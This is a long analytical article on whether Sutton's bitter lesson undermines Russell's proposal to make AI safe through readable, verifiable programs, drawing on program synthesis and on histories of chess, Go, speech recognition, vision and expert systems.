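# The bitter lesson as an objection to making AI safe by building it from explicit programs

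## The objection and the kind of AI system it is aimed at

The bitter lesson is the thesis, drawn from the history of artificial intelligence, that general methods using growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the domain. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (learning from trial, error and reward), proposed it in a short essay in March 2019.

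Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by building powerful systems from explicit programs that people can read and verify. These programs would replace large neural networks, whose knowledge is stored in a vast number of numerical weights that nobody wrote and that are very hard to interpret. Critics often cite the bitter lesson as an objection to this approach. If Sutton is right, systems that rely on general search and learning will outperform the readable ones, whose safety will then do little good. Defenders usually answer that a computer can find programs by searching for them, and that search is one of the methods Sutton recommends.

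### Sutton's essay

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers nonetheless tend to work as if their compute (the amount of computation spent on training a system or on running it) were fixed. On a fixed budget, the obvious way to improve a system is to put in what one knows about the problem. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more compute arrives, and the systems that can use it pull ahead. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and reduces it to four observations:

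1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps at first, and the researcher enjoys it.
3. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough comes in the end from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The argument depends mostly on the third observation, that built-in knowledge hurts in the long run. Hardly anyone disputes that it helps in the short run. Sutton gives three reasons why it hurts later: building in knowledge takes time away from using computation, people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using more compute. The first two reasons concern how researchers behave, and a laboratory that cared enough about safety could presumably overcome them with money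 and patience. The added complexity is a technical problem that good intentions would not remove. Sutton also concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but claims that in practice they tend to.

Search, in Sutton's sense, means that a computer tries many candidates, such as moves in a game or steps in a plan, and keeps those that turn out well. Learning means that the system adjusts itself in response to data or experience, as a Go program does when it plays against itself and comes to estimate which positions win. Neither method has an obvious point at which more computation stops being useful. Sutton words this cautiously, writing that these are the two methods that "seem" to scale arbitrarily.

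*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, distinguishes two readings of the essay. The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The objection to program-based AI requires only the soft reading and the assumption that this pattern will continue.

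Near the end of the essay, Sutton makes the less quoted argument that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, symmetries or other agents, and should not build such ideas into a machine. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture the complexity.

The claim that the contents of minds are endlessly complex is more worrying for anyone who wants readable AI than the historical claim. The historical pattern might break in a new domain, but if a capable mind's contents really are endlessly complex, no short and faithful account of them exists for a person to write, or to read once a machine has written it. Sutton asserts this more than he argues for it. His essay supports it with the record of failed attempts, but the people who made those attempts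 had little compute. Their failures are therefore stronger evidence that nobody has written such an account so far than that the contents of minds are "irredeemably" complex.

### What Sutton says in 2026

In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton gave a milder version of the essay's argument than the one it is known for. He said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge. A mind starts with some, and what it learns becomes prior knowledge for further learning. In his account, people set knowledge against learning in practice because they were attached to existing human knowledge, wanted it to win, and so played learning down. He also said "You need fancy algorithms," provided that they scale with computation and not with human input.

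He also said that the essay owed at least as much to the period of symbolic AI he had lived through as to the events of 2019. Symbolic AI is the older tradition of representing knowledge as logical statements and rules. The essay's targets included the ancestors of program-based AI, so it is no accident that its criticism applies to program-based AI too.

Large language models, the networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, are in Sutton's view both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They turned enormous computation into capability, as the lesson would suggest. But the internet is finite and people wrote it, so the models' dependence on human knowledge may eventually hold them back. ICLR Blogposts go further, arguing that scaling made language models more dependent on human knowledge, and that selecting training data to suit particular benchmarks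 has replaced writing hundreds of rules by hand. If that is even partly right, using human knowledge cannot be what separates the losing methods from the winning ones. The difference is more likely to be whether a researcher has to design each piece of knowledge or a general procedure extracts it, and extracts more when given more compute.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the big question about any system built from explicit knowledge is what keeps that knowledge correct. He thinks the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation that it must keep revising. This is awkward for a verified program, because a proof covers only the version someone checked, and a system that revises itself every day would need its proofs redone every day.

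### Programs, and the search for programs

A program-based system holds its knowledge and decisions in explicit code or logic instead of trained network weights. The opposite extreme is an end-to-end network, a neural network that learns to go from raw input to final output with little hand-built structure in between. Hand-built structure means the rules, features, representations or operators that people put into a system from their own understanding of the problem.

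People can write a program-based system by hand, as they did with the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, or have a computer write it through program synthesis. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that reproduces given examples or satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do.

Suppose that someone wants to shorten a long list of names and supplies two examples:

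- `Grace Hopper` → `G. Hopper`
- `Alan Turing` → `A. Turing`

The computer works in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose designer chose the operators for one class of problems. This one has three: `word(n)` picks out the nth word of the input, `initial(w)` takes the first letter of a word, and `join` strings pieces of text together. The computer builds programs from these operators, shortest first, runs each on both inputs and throws away any that gives a wrong output. In time it arrives at

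`join(initial(word(1)), ". ", word(2))`

which reproduces both examples. The check against the examples is the evaluator, the general name for whatever test, score or proof checker decides whether a candidate program is good.

Anyone who knows the three operators can see, without running the program, that it will turn "John von Neumann" into "J. von". This is an example of legibility, the degree to which a person can predict what a system will do by reading its internals. The error also shows that two examples are too few to determine the program. A program that takes the last word instead of the second fits both pairs equally well and would give "J. Neumann", which wrongly drops "von".

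It is easy to overlook that a person decided in advance that text consists of words and that words have initials. If the operators had handled only single characters, the search would have had to construct the idea of a word out of loops and tests for spaces, and the program would have been several times longer. Longer programs are harder to find. *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018) cites FlashFill, a feature of Excel, as proof that synthesis for text manipulation was good enough to sell, but adds that the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with the length of the code, which at the time made it hard to get beyond a dozen or so lines.

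Two techniques help with this. A guide is a learned model that tells a program search which candidates to try first. A network trained on thousands of text-editing tasks would suggest trying `word` and `initial` early for a task like the one above. Library learning adds code fragments that recur in solved problems to the language as new operators, so that later programs are shorter. If many tasks need `initial(word(1))`, for example, that fragment gets a short name. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025), a survey of methods that combine neural networks with program search, illustrates library learning with a system called DreamCoder. It began with basic arithmetic and list-processing operators, worked through problems simulated from the equations of physics, and built a library that included vector addition and the dot product, neither of which it had been given.

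### The safety case: well-founded AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, has argued that systems of this kind would be safer. He calls the idea well-founded AI. In 2023 he explained the term in *Community Perspective*, an interview for Schmidt Sciences, which had given him a fellowship to pursue the idea. He said people would understand rigorously how the system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. In his lecture slides *Safe AI*, he argues that black-box AI is unlikely ever to support that level of assurance, and lists what would.

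The foundation is what he calls a "decomposable semantic substrate". The medium in which the system keeps its knowledge should have a defined meaning that follows from the meanings of its parts. He prefers a probabilistic programming language. A program in such a language describes how some data could have come about, with probabilities attached, and a general inference procedure works backwards from the actual data to the likely causes.

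Russell's slides contain an example about dishonest people who open many accounts on a website. One line of the program sets the probability that a person is honest. Another gives each honest person one login and each dishonest person many. Other lines set a special rate at which two logins with the same owner do business with each other, and a 0.99 probability that one recommends the other after a transaction. From a record of transactions and recommendations, the inference procedure can work out which logins probably belong to the same person. If it wrongly identifies a customer as dishonest, an analyst can look for the line that contains the bad assumption and change it, whereas a trained network has no comparable line.

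A short program can produce a large system. Russell (2022) reports in *If We Succeed* that the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty began as a probabilistic program that took a few minutes to write, and that when running it may build internal representations with hundreds of thousands of random variables.

Russell wants to derive the properties of the whole agent from well-defined components. If each component meets its description, and the rules for combining components preserve the property that matters, the assembled system has that property too. The final step is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Chaudhuri explains that this favours programs over neural networks because verification tools work efficiently only on programs that are small or divisible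 into parts that can be verified separately. Neural networks are neither, so the tools have handled only fairly small ones.

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people want. Russell argues in the 2022 essay that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly once a machine acts in the real world. He proposes a separate remedy for this, a machine that is uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them. Well-founded AI addresses the different question of whether anyone could establish what a given machine's objectives are.

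### Three places for a program

Whether a system benefits from Russell's argument depends on where in it the explicit program sits.

The program may be the whole system, with its knowledge, reasoning and choices all written as code or logic and all covered by the safety case. Russell's picture comes close to this, except that he expects deep learning to play a crucial role in connecting such systems to raw perceptual data. A proof about the reasoning then holds only if the perception network's output is correct.

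A neural network may instead help find the program, which then runs alone. One way is distillation, in which a search looks for a program that approximates a trained network. Chaudhuri mentions two methods, PIRL and Viper, that produce purely symbolic programs for controlling an agent, which standard verification tools can then check. He also prints a learned program that determines from tracking data whether one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. Its rule is roughly that the mice are sniffing if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar, although the code contains nine fitted numbers. The safety case covers only the program that runs. The network that found it no longer matters once the program has passed its checks, provided those checks are thorough enough to catch a bad program that happens to score well.

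In a borderline case, the program still contains a neural network. Chaudhuri describes controllers that take an action computed by a short formula whenever a stated condition holds, and otherwise let the network choose. To verify such a controller, engineers replace the network with an arbitrary choice and prove that the controller stays safe whatever that choice is. The proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is possible only in situations simple enough for a short condition to identify when any choice is safe.

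Finally, a trained network may make the decisions and write programs as its output. In coding agents built on language models, for example, the model writes code, runs it, examines the result and writes more. Chaudhuri counts these agents as neurosymbolic program synthesis, and on his definition they are. But the safety case covers only the programs they write. An engineer may prove that a sorting routine sorts, but the system that decided to write it, and will decide what to write next, is still a network with unreadable weights. The success of code-writing models is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about whether readable AI can compete.

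### The objection in four premises

Spelled out, the objection runs as follows.

1. The safety of a program-based system comes from structure that people can read and check.
2. As compute grows, other methods overtake those that depend on structure supplied by people.
3. Program-based systems depend on such structure.
4. Developers will not use an overtaken approach to build the most capable systems, so the safety of that approach will not cover them.

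If all four hold, program-based AI may be as safe as Russell says and still leave the most dangerous systems untouched.

The first premise is Russell's own view of where the safety comes from. Sutton's essay, which does not discuss safety, supplies the second. Its criticism of symbolic AI also gives some support to the third.

Russell also seems to accept something close to the fourth premise. The project summary in Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* describes his work as an "alternative bet" to deep learning. He told Schmidt Sciences that the goal is to show that his approach is "both powerful and safe", and so to draw effort away from the "gargantuan and completely mysterious" systems of the big technology firms. There would be less need to show power if safety alone could win developers over. Compulsion could also defeat the premise. Russell's slides describe a world in which hardware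 will not run software without a proof of safety. There, a weaker but certified system might prevail because its rivals could not run.

Even if the objection succeeds, it applies only to the most capable systems. Logic-based methods could be overtaken in general ability and still be useful, as they already are for checking chip designs, controlling access to secure systems and calculating taxes. The second premise is also a forecast, which assumes that compute will keep growing and that future contests between methods will resemble past ones.

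### The reply, and the dilemma behind it

The usual reply denies the third premise by arguing that program synthesis is search, one of Sutton's two scalable methods, so a program-based system need not depend on structure supplied by people. Program synthesis is certainly a form of search. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares it with machine learning. In machine learning, the model is a smooth mathematical function improved by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce error. In program synthesis, the model is a graph of operators from a DSL, found by combinatorial search. Machine learning needs a great deal of data, while synthesis can work from a few examples but faces an explosion in the number of candidate programs. *Presynthesis* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, a "scaling law"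 for program search like the one known from deep learning.

The reply relies on a distinction that the objection blurs, between symbolic systems and hand-built ones. "Symbolic" describes the form in which a system holds its knowledge, while "hand-built" describes where that knowledge came from. An expert system is both, whereas DreamCoder's vector operators are symbolic but were found by a search. Neural networks can also contain hand-built structure. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep the notion of convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. Russell makes the same distinction when he says that modular representations with well-defined meanings are "not necessarily hand-engineered", because a machine could learn them from data. His example is science, a body of explicit and modular knowledge that people ultimately learned from observation.

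This shows that the third premise is not true by definition. The premise may still be true of the systems people actually build, because a search needs a space to search in. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) summarizes synthesis as "signal + search = program", and adds that the method works when a good program exists that is not too long, so powerful primitives are important. People generally supply those primitives. According to *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, an MIT course, better search techniques have let designers shape the space to exclude undesirable solutions and focus the search on "reasonable" programs. Chaudhuri considers it an advantage that users can encode their insights about the solution in the language itself. From Sutton's point of view, this looks like moving human knowledge of the domain from the program into the language.

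The reply that synthesis scales can also prove too much. *Hints and Principles* treats machine learning as another kind of program synthesis, in which the neural network is the program and gradient descent finds it. By that definition a language model is also a synthesised program, so the reply becomes a defence of the systems that Russell wants to replace. To avoid this, the reply has to refer only to explicit programs that people can read, which makes the first premise relevant again.

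Defenders of program-based AI then face a dilemma. If people supply the structure, in the form of a rich language of meaningful operators, the programs are short and readable. But the system depends on what its designers understood, so by the second premise it will stop improving while others continue. If search instead finds the structure, starting from a bare language and inventing its own operators, the system may well scale, but nothing in the search favors operators that people can understand. An operator defined in terms of forty other invented operators can be as opaque as a layer of weights. If Sutton is right that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, they will remain complex when written as code.

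Neither side of this dilemma clearly defeats the approach. Human structure comes in degrees, and a programming language with loops, conditions and arithmetic contains far less knowledge of any one domain than a language with an operator for initials. Some human structure also scales, as convolution did. On the other side, Russell's example of science suggests that a long search can produce knowledge that people can read, although in science people did the searching and had to explain their results to one another.

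A defender might also give up legibility and keep only the proof, since a machine can check a proof about a program even if no human can understand the program. That would preserve much of the safety case if verification can handle the programs that a large search produces and if someone can specify the property to prove. Both conditions are easy to meet for a sorting routine. Specifying the property is harder for an agent that acts in the open world, because of the problem Russell himself warns about, that stated objectives may be incomplete.

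## The historical cases: chess, Go, speech, vision and expert systems

The objection's second premise, that methods built on human-supplied structure fall behind as compute grows, rests mainly on history. Sutton gives each of his four fields a single paragraph, which is too short to show whether a readable program lost because of what people had written into it or because code was a bad way to represent knowledge. If code itself was the problem, programs found by search would do badly too.

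### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It searched through a tree of moves and replies, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. Sutton credits the win to massive search, and custom chips let the machine score about 200 million positions per second. But Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about computing, points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. The function that scored positions used roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. For example, a rook is worth more on an open file, one that no pawn blocks. Deep Blue gave a rook about half the open-file bonus if the blocking pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn. Its designers thought this feature was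 critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

So Deep Blue, the winner in 1997, was an explicit program, and people had written every rule in it. The approach that lost used chess knowledge as a substitute for search. PARADISE, which David Wilkins wrote at Stanford in the late 1970s, used about 200 rules to recognize tactical patterns and propose plans, so that it could solve a problem after examining very few positions. Programs of that kind never came close to the top level of play. Deep Blue's win is evidence against replacing search with hand-coded knowledge, but not against explicit programs.

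Stronger evidence against building chess knowledge into programs came twenty years later. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with no chess knowledge except the rules, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its neural network learned to estimate who is winning and which moves deserve attention from around 60 million games against itself, by Scientific American's count. Earlier programs used alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move, along with many refinements specific to chess. Silver and colleagues (2018) replaced both with a general Monte Carlo tree search, which favors moves that it has rarely tried, that the network assigns a high probability, and that have led to good positions so far.

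In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function was still handcrafted, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, as chess24 reported. Counting draws as half a point, it scored about 57%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 Elo rating points. AlphaZero also searched far fewer positions, 80,000 per second to Stockfish's 70 million in the 2017 preprint. It still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and lost only when given a thirtieth.

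Most of AlphaZero's compute went into training. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that training used about 5,000 specialized chips to generate games. Nobody could have bought that much computation in 1997. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced AlphaZero's method in 1997.

Stockfish's later history is more useful than the match because its developers test individual changes over tens of thousands of games. In August 2020 they added a small neural network that scores positions inside the existing alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 fast games against the handcrafted evaluation, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post quoting the project's documentation, reports that the handcrafted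 evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker and was removed from the code in August 2023. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a blog post, treats Stockfish as a counter-example to Sutton. It compares Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's method with a far larger network, and says Stockfish's developers put a tiny network into an efficient search and "crushed Leela overnight." The results of the leading computer championship, listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, are less dramatic. Stockfish beat Leela by 53.5 to 46.5 in the season that ended in July 2020, before it had a network, and by 54.5 to 45.5 the next season, when it had one. It has won every season since.

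Both sides have trouble explaining those scores. A handcrafted evaluation with a very good search was still winning titles two and a half years after AlphaZero appeared, although Leela had taken the title twice in between. But the handcrafted evaluation then fell so far behind the network that the developers deleted it, much as Sutton would have predicted. Stockfish also needed large-scale learning. The Stockfish 17 announcement calls Leela's data "essential" for training its networks, and the developers of Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish's small network takes little compute to run partly because a larger network has already evaluated so many of the positions it trains on.

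People also still supply chess ideas. Stockfish 18 added hand-designed inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. People choose these features, but the network learns how much each is worth. In the old evaluation, people also set the values, in code that a person could read to find out why the engine rated one position above another. The developers gave up that readable code for playing strength, as one would expect from the fourth premise, although nobody's safety depended on the choice.

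### Go

Until 2006 the best Go programs combined hand-written patterns, rules for estimating territory, and small local searches to work out whether a group of stones could survive. A good club player could beat them. Chess-style search helped little because it needs an evaluation function to score positions, and nobody could write a good one for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics for it.

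Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone got around this in 2006 with an early form of Monte Carlo tree search. It judged a position by playing the game out to the end many times with largely random moves and counting the wins, and it ran more of these playouts on the moves that were doing well. More compute allowed more playouts, which improved its judgment. By 2013 Crazy Stone could beat a former champion who had given it a four-stone head start. Here again, one explicit program had overtaken others, and developers of such programs still used Go patterns, some of them hand-written, to make the playouts more realistic.

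DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, added neural networks trained first on records of human games and then through self-play. It still received hand-designed inputs, such as whether a stone could escape from a certain kind of chase. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and nearly all of those inputs, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. It still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important. *Learning to Play* reports that AlphaZero, which did not use this symmetry, was slightly stronger.

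Go is the strongest of Sutton's cases, because the developers removed one piece of human knowledge after another and the programs improved each time. It wasn't a controlled experiment, since the networks and the training changed too. Every version also kept one hand-written component, the tree search, and without it AlphaGo Zero's rating dropped from about 5,200 to about 3,000. But keeping the search does little for the safety case, because its code, though short and readable, contains almost no knowledge of Go. An engineer who reads it learns very little about why the system prefers a particular move.

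### Speech recognition

In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a five-year program to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Sutton describes it as a contest in which statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat methods based on human knowledge. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. Researchers estimate these probabilities from recordings.

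The actual winner in 1976, Harpy from Carnegie Mellon University, fits the story less neatly because people supplied its grammar, its pronunciation dictionary and its rules for how words run together. A compiler turned these into a network of about 15,000 states, in which every path was a sentence the system could recognize. Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound, at each step keeping only the paths close to the best one so far. It misunderstood about 5% of test sentences. Hearsay-II, from the same university, had separate expert modules that posted and revised guesses in a shared workspace, and it misunderstood 9% at best. Two systems from other contractors failed on more than half of the sentences.

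Harpy borrowed its network form from Dragon, an earlier hidden Markov system at Carnegie Mellon, so Sutton isn't entirely wrong. But Harpy also relied on human knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain Harpy's advantage over Hearsay-II. The more likely explanation is that Harpy's designers put the knowledge into one uniform structure that a simple search could cover quickly. That was encouraging in 1976 for anyone who hoped to search over explicit structures, though it may be less so now.

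Systems that learned from data won out in the following decade. By 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, a hidden Markov system, could recognize about 1,000 words from speakers it had never heard, whereas Harpy had needed tuning to each speaker. Deep networks later replaced the parts of such systems one at a time. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep network for the step that matches sounds to the hidden Markov model's states, and cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Their system kept the hidden Markov model and the pronunciation dictionary, which later end-to-end networks dropped.

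### Computer vision

The vision case has the clearest numbers. In the annual ImageNet challenge, programs learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs and then named the main object in new ones, choosing among 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right name was not among its five guesses. The leading entries in 2010 and 2011 computed features that researchers had designed, such as SIFT, and fed them to a trained classifier. SIFT summarizes the directions in which brightness changes around a point. The winners' error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 the best entry of this type reached 26.2%, while AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, reached 15.3%.

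Progress from hand-designed features had apparently leveled off, as Sutton's third observation predicts. But AlexNet also had hand-built structure, most importantly convolution, which Yann LeCun and others had used in networks since the late 1980s. The systems it beat already learned a good deal from data. The contest was therefore between features that people designed and features that a network learned, and none of the competing systems was a readable program.

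### Expert systems and Cyc

Sutton's essay leaves out expert systems, the projects that most resemble program-based general AI. These systems stored knowledge as if-then rules, which engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Some worked well. MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s with about 500 rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, outside experts accepted 65% of its recommendations for meningitis patients, a higher share than any of the five Stanford specialists received. It never went into clinical use. From 1980, the computer manufacturer DEC used XCON to turn customers' orders into complete lists of parts, and the system is estimated to have saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

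XCON also showed how much work such a system takes to maintain. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and DEC's engineers were changing roughly half of them every year as products changed. Faster computers could run the rules more quickly, but people still had to write them, and their labor did not get exponentially cheaper.

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to overcome the narrowness of expert systems. His team set out to write down, in formal logic, the common sense that specialists' rules take for granted, such as the fact that people stay dead once they have died. Lenat expected Cyc to know enough after about a decade to learn most of the rest by reading, but it never reached that point. Common estimates put the total effort at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades, which produced tens of millions of logical statements. Companies and government agencies paid for applications,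 but Cyc's developers published few results that would allow a comparison with other systems, so nobody can say how far it fell behind them.

Cyc had trouble with search as well as with writing down knowledge. According to Lenat, its general theorem prover was so slow that the team eventually switched it off and relied on more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules. The team therefore had to write much of the reasoning by hand, as well as the knowledge. This is a clear example of Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge makes a method less able to use general search.

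Before Cyc, Lenat had tried to get a computer to discover the knowledge. His program AM (1976) made small changes to short programs in the language Lisp, looking for interesting mathematical concepts. It found prime numbers but then stopped finding much of interest. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that AM had done well largely because short Lisp programs often correspond to meaningful ideas in elementary mathematics. The language had supplied much of the structure, a dilemma that program synthesis still faces. But AM ran on a 1970s computer, so its failure is weak evidence of what the same search would do with modern compute.

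### What people still supply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity has moved to other parts of the work. People designed convolution so that networks would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They also design the architecture and training procedure for each problem, collect the data, and label it with what they want the system to learn. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without people. He also argues that networks lack knowledge people have, such as color constancy, the ability to recognize a color in different light. A network for self-driving cars misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no human driver would make, because one sign is red and the other is white.

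Later work has partly tested the point about convolution. Vision Transformers, introduced in 2020, cut an image into patches and learn which patches matter to one another. *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* reports that they reached the best results once they had trained on more than 300 million images. So a network can learn what Brooks thought people should build in, but it takes a lot of training, as he said it would. His broader claim that people remain involved is true, but it does little to defend program-based AI. Labeling a million photographs takes human effort, but the labelers don't have to explain how to recognize a dog, as someone writing a rule would.

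Brooks also argues that cost will stop the trend, since chips are improving more slowly and trained networks use too much power. Nielsen agrees that chip progress is slowing but still guesses that computation per dollar will grow by another factor of a million over a few decades. He also expected that organizations would become willing to spend many millions of dollars to train one network, which they have since done. Cost and power use are still good reasons to build structure into a system for a device with a small battery, but they are weaker reasons to expect that the most capable systems will be structured.

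Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued in reply to Sutton in April 2019 that a learner must fill the gaps between its examples with assumptions. If it has plenty of data, the assumptions hardly matter and people can leave them out, but if data is scarce, human knowledge has to fill the gaps. Go and chess are unusual because their rules are a perfect simulator, so a computer can generate as much data as its compute allows. There is no such simulator for events in the physical world such as rare traffic accidents.

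Convolution lost its advantage only when image collections became enormous. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that standard deep learning is nearly hopeless on some problems in particle physics until researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically." Anna Rogers (2026) argues in a set of slides that synthetic text can teach a language model what a summary looks like, but that people must keep supplying the facts.

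Welling's argument limits the second premise to domains where developers can also get or generate more data. In those domains, more compute still overtakes hand-built structure. Unfortunately for program-based AI, the structure that holds up best is the kind found in physics, where a few exact symmetries cover a great deal. Common sense can't be covered by a few exact rules, as Cyc's developers found. One reader commented under Brooks's post that the trick is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones, and that it isn't obvious how to do this.

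### The choice of cases

Sutton chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out. Nielsen points to other software, such as operating systems and pocket calculators, which programmers write in ordinary code and nobody builds with deep learning. He says algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress in factoring large integers than faster hardware has. He objects to the possible reply that these are not AI problems, because it defines AI as whatever hand-written programs are bad at, which would make the bitter lesson true by definition.

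Nielsen is right that the sample is biased, but his own cases are biased too. Anyone can state exactly what answer a calculator should give, and that statement is nearly a method for computing it. A win in chess is also easy to recognize, but nobody can write down how to get one. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* notes that all of Sutton's fields have clear goals like this, as well as data that is easy to obtain. A general agent working in a company or a government would often have neither a clear goal nor an exact specification, so neither Sutton's examples nor Nielsen's closely resemble the systems the objection is about. Common-sense reasoning is a closer case, and the hand-written approach did badly at it.

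The cases also give no timetable. Nielsen complains that "ultimately," in Sutton's claim about what is most effective, could mean five years or a hundred. In chess, 23 years passed between Deep Blue's victory and the first neural evaluation in Stockfish. A readable system that stayed competitive for that long might be in use when safety matters most, and a forecast about the long run would then be no argument against building it.

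It is also hard to tell from these histories how much of each victory was due to compute. AlexNet ran on faster chips than earlier convolutional networks, but it also had far more labeled images and several new training techniques. AlphaGo Zero had a new network design as well as more self-play. The facts of both cases are consistent with the view that ideas matter most.

The histories show repeatedly, in quite different fields, that hand-written knowledge stopped improving results while learned knowledge kept getting better. This substantially supports the second premise for hand-written systems. The support extends to synthesized programs only if the third premise is also true of them, and AM was the only losing system that had found its own programs by search.

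## Measured comparisons of built-in structure and scale

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much of the progress in five fields was due to compute. They collected records of systems' performance and compute use, and fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation in performance explained |
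|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | error falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Offshore oil drilling (BP) | 33 | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the time trend |

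Compute and performance both rose for decades, so anything else that rose over the same period, such as accumulated programming skill, would fit the performance data similarly well. Thompson and colleagues credit the gains to compute together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They also cite an estimate that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. That is hard to reconcile with the 12% of progress in chess that they attribute to everything except compute. To show that compute causes the improvement, they rely on engineers' own tests. For example, US government forecasters let a calculation run longer than it normally could and check whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that compute helps, but not how much of the progress it accounts for. Some of the samples are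 also very small. The protein result comes from the five systems whose compute the researchers could establish after reviewing about 200 papers, and the oil result comes from one company, although they intended to include four.

The study also doesn't separate systems by how much human knowledge they contain. Its weather forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. These programs use extra compute to divide the atmosphere into smaller blocks, and each doubling of resolution takes about eight times the computation. Oil companies' programs solve equations for how seismic waves travel through rock. Both kinds of program are explicit and full of human knowledge, and they kept improving with compute for decades, which counts against the claim that gains from built-in knowledge always level off. But since 2023, neural networks trained on past weather, such as DeepMind's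 GraphCast, have matched or beaten the physics programs on many standard measures, although a physics program helped reconstruct the weather records they learned from.

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, examined whether computer-vision researchers have come to follow Sutton's advice. They sampled about 200 papers from each year of CVPR, a leading vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. Three language models scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on each of five questions, such as whether the method relies on learning rather than human engineering and whether it scales with computation. The scores for learning and scalability rose, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, while the score for search stayed roughly level. Papers with higher total scores tended to have more citations, but the total score explained at most 17% of the variation in citations (in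 2015) and less than 10% in every year from 2018.

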